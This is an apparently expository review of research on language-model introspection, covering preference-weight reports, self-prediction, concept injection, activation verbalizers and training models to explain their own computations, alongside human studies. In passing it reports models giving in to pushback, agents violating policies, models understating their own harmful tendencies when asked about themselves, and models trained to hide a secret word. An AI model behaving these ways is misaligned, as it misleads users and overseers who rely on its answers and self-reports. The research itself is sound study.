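Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the first stage with open models so that they could examine the models' internals. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, to choose for 100 characters with random preferences. All five learned to choose well, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the installed weights and those inferred from their choices. Only the largest also came to report its installed weights accurately.

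Even that model learned to report its weights much later than it learned to choose by them. Early in training, its choices followed the installed weights with a correlation of 0.82, but the correlation between its reports and its choices was about 0.25. Three times as far into training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had trained the model only on choices. So a model can follow a weighting rule closely while being largely unable to state it, and further training on choices alone can be enough to improve its reports.

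Before any fine-tuning, all but the smallest model had given reports that matched their choices better than chance. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that common sense guided both the choices and the reports, the same difficulty as with Jean Valjean's cereal. When the weights were random, common sense could no longer help, and the match disappeared. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters even tended to report liking what they chose against, which nobody has explained.

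The delay may occur only in some models or with some ways of questioning them. Of the two versions of Google's Gemma 4 tested, only the larger learned to report its weights well, and its reports either improved together with its choices or stayed poor. When the large Qwen3 model could reason in writing before it answered, its reports were fairly accurate even early in training. It may have used the written reasoning to imagine a few choices and work out the weights from them, but the study doesn't examine this.

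Atkinson and colleagues think a model can report a preference only if the network stores it early enough for the layers that produce descriptions to use it. They tested this on the model with 14 billion weights, which couldn't report its preferences accurately after training in all 40 layers. When they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports were much better. When they trained only later layers, its reports were unrelated to its choices or opposed to them. The same pattern appeared with the rule 3x + 2, which a model could state after training in one early layer but hardly ever after training in all of them.

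They also looked for signs that choices and reports share a cause. They built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new character's preferences, but one started from the early version of the large model and the other from the later one. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the new adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, on a measure where 1 means identical proportions. Then they switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

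This is evidence against causal bypassing in the accurate reporters, because it suggests that their choices and reports draw on the same stored preferences. But the evidence is about groups, and some accurate reporters had low similarity scores. Atkinson and colleagues note that such a model might be confabulating correctly. A model could also report from stored preferences without observing its decision as it happens, so the objection about retrieved facts still stands.

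### Stockings and job applicants

The best-known psychology findings on how people explain their choices are discouraging. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have affected their choice, virtually everyone said no.

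Another experiment measured such errors across several influences at once. Women read the file of a job applicant and then rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed. The researchers varied five details between files, including whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee at her interview. They compared the ratings to measure how much each detail had affected them, and asked the readers how much they thought it had. The readers were very accurate about their ratings of intelligence, with a correlation of 0.94 between reported and actual effects. For the other three ratings, the correlations were −0.31, 0.11 and 0.14.

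A second group, who hadn't read any file, guessed how such details would affect their judgment. Their guesses closely matched the readers' reports, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99, and were right and wrong in the same cases. These correlations are rough because each rests on only five details. But if the readers had used information about their own thinking, their reports would probably have differed more from strangers' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on shared ideas about what usually causes what. They suggested that people feel certain of an explanation when the supposed cause is noticeable and plausible, whether or not it had any effect.

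Nisbett and Wilson also argued that even a very accurate report is no evidence of self-awareness unless it is more accurate than an observer's. Earlier studies had found that stockbrokers and clinical psychologists could report to some extent how they weighed different indicators, but these professionals had studied rules for doing so and might just have been repeating them. Nisbett and Wilson wanted researchers to ask such people what weights a colleague would use and check whether the answers were any less accurate. Plunkett and colleagues used a control of this kind when they asked the original models about Macbeth's weights.

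### People who know their weights

People reported their weights much more accurately in a more recent study, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Each participant made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, which differed on nine attributes, and then reported how much they had cared about each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with weights inferred from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films. About half of the participants in the studies of homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but when such participants were excluded the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Before seeing the results, 147 decision scientists had predicted a correlation of 0.44 for homes.

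The study also included observers, who saw all of one participant's choices and earned more money the better they identified the weights. Their average correlation was 0.17 lower than the participants' own for homes and 0.25 lower for films. So a careful observer could achieve most of the participants' accuracy about homes, but the participants had some further source of information. Morris and colleagues think this source was probably introspection. It could also have been memories of earlier choices or private theories about their tastes, although participants with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

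The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Their shoppers overlooked the effect of an article's position on a table, which hardly anyone would consider a reason for choosing it. The participants choosing homes saw the nine attributes laid out in a table, had to wait seven seconds before each choice and were told to notice how they were choosing. They then answered questions about those same attributes. Someone could report all nine weights correctly and still not realize that they favoured homes on the right-hand side of the screen. Similarly, a language model could fill in five numbers correctly and still leave out the effect of an option's position, because none of the numbers is for position.

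Adam Morris worked on both the research on models and the research on people, which share a method. It can score anything that chooses between options and answers questions, however the choice comes about inside a brain or a network. Before training on reports, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.54 and 0.50, about as accurate as people were about films. After training, they scored 0.74 and 0.75, about as accurate as people were about homes. Plunkett and colleagues conclude that models can report their weights about as accurately as humans.

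That comparison needs some caution because the participants had just made 100 choices and could remember some of them, whereas the models answered in fresh conversations. The participants also hadn't practised on correct answers. The human figures are averages of a separate correlation for each person, while those for the models pool 500 weights from 100 agents. The pooled figures therefore depend on whether a model uses the scale in the same way for Macbeth as for Thor, while differences between people in how they use the scale don't affect the human figures. Similar scores also don't imply that people and models relied on the same kind of information, since the observers scored respectably without any inside information.

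### What a weighting rule leaves out

An accurate report of weights expresses more than the existential knowledge that some preference guides one's choices. It rules out nearly all other sets of preferences, so it expresses identifying knowledge of a rule. But the question already supplies the rule's form, five attributes with a weight for each, so the model only has to fill in the numbers.

People do worse when they also have to identify the form of their decision procedure. Morris and colleagues described three common shortcuts and asked participants which they had used. One was to decide by a single attribute, another was to give equal weight to every attribute that mattered, and the third was to note only which option was better on each attribute, ignoring by how much. Only 35% to 47% of participants described their method correctly on all three counts, compared with about 17% by chance.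 Morris and colleagues think people are even less likely to have access to the finer details of how their brains carry out a choice.

The question of what form the procedure takes has hardly come up for models, because the experimenters installed a weighted sum and then asked about its weights. *Self-Interpretability* presents the weights as part of the models' internal processes. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) instead treats the experiment as one about features of a model's outputs, which it contrasts with internal mechanisms. The second description is more accurate, since the researchers inferred the weights from choices alone, and different procedures can produce the same choices.

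Macbeth's rule, for instance, allows at least two procedures. A network could calculate a total for each flat, 12 and 32, and choose the flat with the larger total. Or it could compare the flats one attribute at a time, getting −30 for floor area, 20 for ceiling height and −10 for the walk, and choose B because the sum is negative. Both procedures use the same weights and make the same choice for every pair of flats, so a perfect report of the weights would be true of either. To find out which one a model uses, an experimenter would have to run replacement tests on the two totals and the three differences.

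## Testing whether a report comes from the model's own workings

A model can describe itself correctly without using any information about itself. If a user asks a chatbot whether it sometimes abandons a correct answer when people push back, "yes" is likely to be correct because many chatbots do. The people who rated job applicants for Nisbett and Wilson, and the models that reported Macbeth's weights, may also have given their reports without using information about themselves.

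To find out where a self-report comes from, researchers can check whether it is more accurate than an outsider's description of the model. They can also change something inside the model and see whether the report changes.

### Four criteria

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic counts a self-report as introspective only if it meets four criteria:

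- Accuracy: the description is true. Haiku's claim that it carried the 1 apparently fails here.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on what it describes, so it would have been different if the internal state had been different. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because its developers trained it to say so is accurate but not grounded.
- Internality: the influence runs through the network and not through text the model has already written. A model that keeps returning to one topic may notice this by reading its own sentences, but so could anyone else.
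- Metacognitive representation: the network represents a fact about its own state before putting it into words.

The last criterion is the hardest to test. Suppose researchers stimulate neurons that push a model towards the word "love", then ask what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about" and continue with "love" only because the stimulation made that word the most probable. Lindsey therefore prefers to ask whether the model notices an unexpected thought. A push towards "love" doesn't by itself produce the answer "yes", so the network has to process the state further to give that answer. He regards this as indirect evidence of metacognitive representations and says he has not demonstrated them directly.

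### Reading the thermometer

Researchers disagree about how much of this a definition of introspection should require. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), by Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, proposes a "lightweight" definition, under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the two. In their example, a model writes a sentence about elephants and then judges from the sentence whether its temperature is high or low. Temperature is a setting that controls how often the model picks improbable tokens. A high temperature makes the sentence odder, which leads the model to answer "high".

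*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can then correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer too. The paper proposes that introspection must give a system information about its internal states more reliably than any process that is available to a third party and uses the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation is needed because an outsider with a copy of the weights and unlimited computing time could work out anything about the network.

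They then repeated the temperature experiment with four GPT and Gemini models. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and usually reported a low one when it asked for a factual sentence, largely regardless of the real setting. In a second experiment, they used only sentences written at very high or very low temperatures. The models judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than other models that saw the same prompt and sentence.

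Temperature is an awkward choice for such a test because it takes effect only after the network has computed its probabilities, so the network can learn about it only from the tokens the system picks. A model could still have had an advantage over outsiders by comparing those tokens with its own predictions, but these models showed no such advantage.

### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

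Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested for privileged access by training an outsider as well as the model itself. They worked as follows:

1. They recorded how a model, M1, responded to thousands of prompts.
2. They fine-tuned M1 to answer questions about its own responses, such as what the second character would be.
3. They fine-tuned another model, M2, on the same facts about M1.
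4. They tested both on new sets of prompts.

For example, if M1 would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Both models had to answer immediately, without writing out the response.

After this training, Llama 70B predicted its own responses correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own responses correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Because each model predicted itself better than the other model did, a difference in capability alone can't explain the gap. A shortage of examples doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving at about 35%, after 10,000 examples.

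Binder and colleagues also changed the behaviour that the model had to predict. They took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any questions about its own behaviour. Where its responses changed, its predictions matched the new responses 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7% of the time. If the model had been relying on a memorized description of its old behaviour, its predictions would have matched the old responses more often than the new ones.

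They suggest that the models simulate themselves, with some layers computing "Fuji" and later layers extracting the second letter. This would explain why the models failed on questions about long responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, because a network can't compose a whole story before producing its first token. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" It was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time.

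Self-simulation is a kind of privileged access because an outsider can't run M1's weights inside its own network. But it provides only an output. Lindsey prefers to call this self-modelling and reserve "introspection" for access to internal states.

### What if the outsider is nearly identical?

Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so M2 may have done badly because it was a poor model of M1. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for an advantage that remains when the outsider is very similar. They used 21 open models and pairs of sentences, S₁ and S₂, in which only one sentence is grammatical. A model's preference can be calculated directly from the probabilities it assigns:

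ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

They also asked each model questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and calculated a second preference, ΔMeta, from the probabilities of its possible answers. Then they correlated model A's ΔMeta with model B's ΔDirect for every pair of models, including each model paired with itself. If A has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a near-copy's probabilities. A near-copy could be the same kind of model trained from a different random start.

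They found no such advantage. All the models were better than chance at judging grammar by either method, so they could understand the questions. But the correlation between the two preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model, and models matched near-copies of themselves about as well as they matched themselves. The result was the same when the models chose between two possible next words, including in random word sequences where neither choice was correct.

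This is a serious objection to Binder and colleagues, who didn't control for similarity in this way. But the two studies are compatible, because Song and colleagues tested models without training in self-prediction, and Binder's models also did poorly before such training. A better test would combine the designs by training a near-copy of M1 to predict M1. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning their tendencies to respond in certain ways, and that this access emerges without explicit training. It also reports that performance doesn't simply carry over between models or tasks.

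### What one model does not share with others

People are more likely to ask a model how often it would give in to pressure or break a rule than to ask it about a second character or a choice between two words. *Strangers to Themselves* tested models' descriptions of their own tendencies on nine evaluations and 12 model configurations. Each evaluation covers a range of conditions. In the one about giving in to pushback, the conditions are academic subjects, and the researchers measured how often each model abandoned correct answers in each subject. They then asked the model to predict these rates and correlated its predictions with the measurements.

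A model can do well on this test if it knows how AI models in general behave. The researchers therefore estimated how much of each model's behaviour is specific to it. Let r be the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models. Let c be the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach, given the noise in the measurements. Then:

specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

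If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, for example, about 56% of the reliable variation is specific to the model. In tests of which subjects a model finds hard, the estimated share was about 4%, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. It reached about 97% in tests of whether models acting as agents violate policies. The share is an upper limit on what self-knowledge could add, since a model may have stable peculiarities that it cannot report.

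The self-descriptions captured very little of this:

| What the predictor received | Model predicting itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 (same model, asked about AI agents in general) |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28 (another model with the same record) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 (same model, asked about AI agents in general) |

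The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did, with a correlation of 0.35. That comparison is a little unfair, because averaging cancels out the errors of individual models. A fairer one compares a single model's answers with its own behaviour and with other models' behaviour. Answers given after seeing the exact questions had a correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

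The researchers also removed everything that the other models' average behaviour could predict. After that, the contribution of direct self-reports was indistinguishable from zero. Predictions made with the exact questions added a little, with a correlation of 0.12, but this could partly reflect skill at reading the questions rather than self-knowledge. More capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, did not give detectably better self-reports, though the data can't exclude a modest improvement.

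Asking models about themselves instead of AI agents in general had one consistent effect, which was to lower their predicted rates by 0.15 on the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful.

Fine-tuning a model on its own measured behaviour made its self-predictions more accurate, but also changed the behaviour. After training on records of its tendency to agree, Qwen2.5-72B predicted its new tendencies with a correlation of 0.85, up from 0.76. Its predictions matched its old tendencies even better, at 0.95, so it was partly describing its behaviour before training. The researchers say the predictions of Llama-3.3-70B, whose behaviour changed most, also matched its old behaviour better, but their table shows the opposite, with 0.93 for the new behaviour and 0.74 for the old.

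Training can also make a model easier for anyone to predict. On a test of demographic bias, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.22 after training. The correlation between the other models' average and Llama's behaviour also rose, by 0.13, even though that average is calculated without asking Llama anything. Only the remaining 0.09 of the increase might reflect self-knowledge.

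Finally, the researchers trained Llama as Binder and colleagues had. The accuracy of its reports about single responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, while the correlation for its general tendencies barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that the next response is already represented in the activations, so training only has to connect it to the model's report, but that a rate across many situations is in the weights "only procedurally", meaning that the model behaves in a certain way without representing the rate anywhere. This resembles the difference between carrying out a procedure and being able to state it. The researchers present their explanation as a hypothesis because they did not examine any activations.

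### Injecting a concept

A model may not need privileged access even to answer questions about its own activations, because the text it reads largely determines them. Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did about as well as the models or better. To test whether a report depends on an internal state, researchers need to change the state while keeping the text the same.

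Lindsey did this with a method he calls concept injection:

1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and record the activations in one layer just before it responds.
2. Subtract the average activations for the same request with other words. The result is a steering vector that roughly represents bread.
3. In a new conversation, explain that researchers may inject "thoughts" into the model, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
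4. In some trials, multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it to the activations, from just before the question until the end of the response. In control trials, add nothing.
5. Count a success only if the model reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept and then names the concept correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time of the 2025 study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the publicly released Claude models produced a false alarm in 100 control trials. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is far below 20%.

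The injected vectors did not make the model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer is no, so a general bias toward "yes" does not explain its reports. When the prompt invited the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, it still reported an injection in 18% of trials, so it was not claiming to detect a thought just so it could talk about bread. However, the reports depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When the researchers only asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", just 2 of 50 responses suggested introspection.

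These reports are grounded, because the text was the same in all trials and only the activations differed. They also meet the internality criterion, since the model reported the injection before writing anything from which it could have inferred it. But this applies only to noticing the injection and naming the concept. In one example, the model added that a thought about shouting seemed "overly intense", which may be an embellishment.

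### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Later studies suggest that noticing an injected concept and naming it are separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. At the best layer for detection, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent responses, with no false alarms in 30 control trials. But it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. Its 4,733 wrong guesses had no apparent connection with the injected concept, and 74.8% of them were "apple".

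They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. A correct guess doesn't require further self-knowledge, because injecting a vector for bread makes a model more likely to say "bread" anyway. This fits the finding that the models named the concept correctly much less often when the injection stopped before they began to respond.

Their controls also make detection look less impressive. In many layers, injection made Qwen say that another model had received a thought about as often as it said this about itself. Even in a layer where this problem was small, Qwen claimed to feel as if it had hands in 29% of trials, and it answered "yes" in 16.3% of trials when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported thoughts in its own activations more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald still think some detection is real.

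Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell an injection into their activations from a strange prompt. In the "gaslight" condition, they told the model that it was obsessed with some concept but did not change its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often classified these trials as injections. When the researchers added text manipulation as a possible answer, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models may therefore be detecting unusual states, whatever the cause.

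The reports could still be grounded, since a prompt about an obsession presumably does put the network into an unusual state. But "something is unusual" may be true and grounded while "somebody changed my activations" is only a guess. Singh and colleagues also object that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number became too large. Its reports would be accurate and grounded, but few people would call this self-monitoring.

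The detection rate also depends on how willing a model is to report. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma3-27B claimed to detect an injected thought in about 40% of trials before its post-training, whether or not one had been injected. After post-training, it had no false alarms but detected few injections. The researchers then removed the direction in its activations associated with refusing requests. At the strength they used, detections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. So a low detection rate doesn't prove that the model lacks the information.

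### How a network produces such a report

That study also traced how Gemma detects an injection. Some features promote the answer "No" by default. Other features, in earlier layers, respond to the disturbance and suppress the first group. The researchers found these features with transcoders, the kind of imitation used to trace Haiku's addition.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) worked directly on the networks' attention heads, the units that select earlier tokens and copy information from them. They gave three open models a prompt with ten labelled tokens and either injected a concept at one of them or did nothing. The model had to name the position or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't get clues from its own text.

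| | Named the right position | Answered "none" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Random guessing would pick the right position 10% of the time. The scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers selected the 300 concepts that each model located best. Performance also depended heavily on the labels. When the positions were labeled with digits in a shuffled order, LLaMA correctly answered "none" in only 13% of the trials without an injection.

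Two small groups of heads had different roles. The researchers call 32 heads in the middle layers gate heads. When they replaced the outputs of such heads with outputs from a run without an injection, the models answered "none" much more often. In a later layer, one or two router heads helped determine which position the model named. When the researchers made these heads attend to a different position, the models tended to name that position instead.

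The researchers then combined the gate heads' outputs from one run with the router heads' outputs from another, in which the injection was at a different position. The model named the position from the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials, and the one from the gate heads' run in only 3% to 5%. So the gate heads mainly control whether the model reports a change, and the router heads mainly control where it says the change is.

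Zou and colleagues, unlike the critics, argue that detecting an anomaly should be called a form of introspective access if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the state into words. Either way, the study illustrates the difference between knowing a state and knowing a procedure. The models could often report where their activations had changed, but this is no evidence that they could report how they had detected the change. The researchers discovered the gate and router heads by intervening on the networks.

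### From states to procedures

A representation of bread in a network's activations is a state, whereas a procedure is a relation between many states, because it determines how one leads to the next. For example, when a network adds the numbers from 1 to 4, a running total passes through 6 on the way to 10, while the formula (4 × 5) / 2 passes through 20. A network that detected 20 in its own activations would not know from this alone that it was using the formula, because the 20 might have no effect on the answer.

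Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing such a relation. He made Claude Opus 4.1 answer a question with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally replied that it was an accident. But if he injected the vector for bread into the activations before the word, the model often accepted the word as intentional and invented a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the word didn't have a similar effect.

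The reply therefore depends on the model's earlier activations. But it is wrong about what produced the word, because the experimenter put the word there. The model seems to treat a match between an earlier state and a later word as a sign that the state led to the word. So a self-report can be sensitive to the right states and still get the procedure wrong.

An equivalent test for procedures would have to change which states the answer depends on while keeping the question and the answer the same. For example, experimenters could train a network that can add either with a formula or by keeping a running total, and find an internal switch between the two. They would first need to confirm with replacement tests that the switch works. When the network uses the formula, changing 20 to 22 in its activations should change the answer from 10 to 11, while changing the running total from 6 to 7 should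 have no effect. When it keeps a running total, the results should be reversed.

The experimenters would then set the switch at random, let the network answer, and ask in the same conversation which of the two methods it had just used. An outsider who saw only the text would be right half the time. In some trials, the experimenters would also need to add an equally strong vector that left the procedure unchanged, to see how often the network reported a change that had not occurred. They should also vary the numbers, since a report about the procedure should stay the same when only the intermediate values change.

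Even a network that passed might only be detecting the switch, which is itself a state, much as Claude detected bread. The experimenters could check this by leaving the switch alone and blocking the route it normally selects, forcing the network to use the other one. They could also insert a 20 where it would not affect the answer while the network was keeping a running total. If the network then reported that it had used the formula, it would be reporting what its activations contained rather than how it had used them. The same controls would apply to a model trained to explain itself.

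## Training models to explain their own computations

MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, could explain its advice by displaying the rules it had applied. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that language models have no such rules to display, so researchers have begun training models to describe their own computations. They use interpretability methods to find out what happens inside a network, then fine-tune a model on the findings.

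### Where the correct answers come from

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, by researchers at MIT and the research organization Transluce, covers three kinds of question:

- What does an internal feature represent? If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names". The correct answers came from Neuronpedia, a public collection of feature descriptions that language models wrote after seeing texts in which each feature was active.
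- What happens if someone alters the activations? The model completes "Paris is the capital of". The researchers replace some of its activations at one token with activations from "Rome is the capital of" and record whether the answer changes, for instance from France to Italy.
- Which part of the input decides the answer? The researchers add a hint such as "The answer is B" to a multiple-choice question, then remove it and record how the answer changes.

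The explainer is the model being fine-tuned, and the target is the model it describes. For questions about features and altered activations, the explainer's input contains the relevant list of numbers in place of a word. The explainer has to give the result without running the experiment.

With Qwen3-8B as the target, the explainers had to state both whether the output would change and what it would be:

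| Explainer | Correct about altered activations | Correct about removed hints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

When Llama was the target, Llama scored higher than Qwen, 48.6% to 41.7% on altered activations and 63.8% to 56.7% on hints. So Qwen's lead in the table doesn't just mean it is better at explaining models in general.

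The scores for altered activations are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they seem. The prompts listed the possible answers, and Qwen still scored 59.9% when the researchers trained it without showing it the new activations. Most of its accuracy therefore came from the text and the description of where the change was made. Even without the activations, Qwen beat Llama, which did receive them, so more than half of Qwen's lead can't have come from reading them. The correct answers to the question about hints come from comparing two outputs, so that question doesn't concern the network's internals.

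### The model itself or a close relative

For questions about features, the researchers used Llama-3.1-8B as the target and compared more explainers. They used two scores, both out of 100. One measures how closely a description matches Neuronpedia's. The other measures how well a description of a complete activation predicts which words in other texts produce similar activations.

| Source of the description | Match for new features | Prediction for complete activations |
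|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Llama also learned about itself from little data. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71% of its final score for matching descriptions, while Qwen reached 35%.

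The researchers conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier release with very similar activations, explained the target model as well as the target explained itself. In the previous section's grammar experiments, near-copies likewise predicted a model as well as it predicted itself. In a repeat with Gemma-2-9B, the version trained to follow instructions scored 57% at explaining the original model's features, while the original model scored 43%. Similar activations clearly help, but being the same model doesn't seem to matter.

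Singh and colleagues attribute the advantage to the architecture. A network already works with its own kind of activations, while a different network first has to learn to translate them. This explains the results for features well, but it can't explain the results for hints, where the explainer received only text. The hint results are less secure, though, because *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained to judge claims about their own behaviour and each other's, each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

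### The model, the copy or the pair

In the main study, the researchers keep the target model fixed and train a copy to explain it. They acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense, because fine-tuning changes the copy's outputs. They consider it more useful to explain an existing model than to require the explainer and target to stay identical.

The choice keeps the correct answers from changing during training, but makes it harder to say which network knows what. The copy can describe the procedure that the target runs, but it may no longer run that procedure itself, and the target can't describe it. At best, there is some procedure that the copy knows the target runs. This is knowledge about another network, not the self-knowledge written earlier as ∃p K R(p).

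One could also credit the model and its explainer, taken together, with knowing the procedure. The researchers got nearly the same score for feature descriptions (76.0) when they trained only an adapter, which a user can turn off while the model answers and turn on when it explains. The combined system can run the procedure and answer questions about it. But for questions about activations, it gets its information through a channel the experimenters built, like the person who learned of a fever by reading a thermometer.

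Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, recorded how Qwen3-8B's answers changed when they removed a hint, then trained the same model to describe those changes. They used a penalty to discourage training from altering the model's answers, but training still altered some of them, so the descriptions it was learning became partly out of date.

When the model's old and new behaviour called for different descriptions, it described the new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for judging people's conduct in personal disputes and 63% for predicting refusals. Without the penalty, the model's answers changed more, and its descriptions fitted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour.

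Guo and colleagues also replaced activations at many places in the network and compared the effects on answers and descriptions. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and 0.53 in the one trained without it. This is good evidence that the reports are grounded, and in this case the model itself has the knowledge. But it knows how a hint affects its answer, and many different procedures could produce the same effect.

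*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that researchers can't compute correct explanations once and reuse them, because an explanation is correct only for a particular model's current decisions. But Guo and colleagues found that old explanations can still work as training material if they stay close enough to the model's behaviour.

### Does the text come from the activations?

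Other methods use a second model, a verbalizer, to turn a target model's activations into text. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a prompt for an ordinary model. Latent Interpretation Tuning trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. If the target model processes text about the United States and the verbalizer names the dollar as the currency, "dollar" may have been in the target's activations. But the verbalizer may instead have decoded only "United States" and supplied the currency itself.

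Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with questions about currencies, athletes' sports and similar facts. They used three controls:

1. They gave the verbalizer's model the original text and no activations. With Llama, it answered 64% of the questions correctly, the same as the trained verbalizer and more than Patchscopes (38%). With Ministral, another open model, the text alone did better than either method.
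2. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then gave an ordinary Llama only the reconstruction. It also averaged 64%, so the activations contained enough of the text to explain the trained verbalizer's score.
3. They used verbalizers and targets that knew different things. When the verbalizer knew something that the target didn't, it tended to answer from its own knowledge.

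These results show that a convincing test needs information that is absent from both the text and the verbalizer's weights. They don't rule out that verbalizers sometimes read such information from activations.

Tests of activation oracles come closer to this. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned copies of models on about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of neighbouring words. It applied an oracle to 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to make the user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle was a copy of Gemma from before this training, and the prompts didn't contain the word.

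The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, so some of its information must have come from the activations. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes concepts that are present in the activations but that an oracle does not put into words, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent. Even a correct answer such as "gold" identifies the secret word without explaining how the model chooses its clues.

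### Explanations without labels

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders do without correct answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One copy turns an activation h into a text, and the other turns the text back into an activation ĥ. The training rewards texts that make the error ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The usual measure of success is

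1 − (average error) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation),

which reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models. Nothing in this objective requires the text to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers start by training on summaries written by Claude and penalize large departures from that style.

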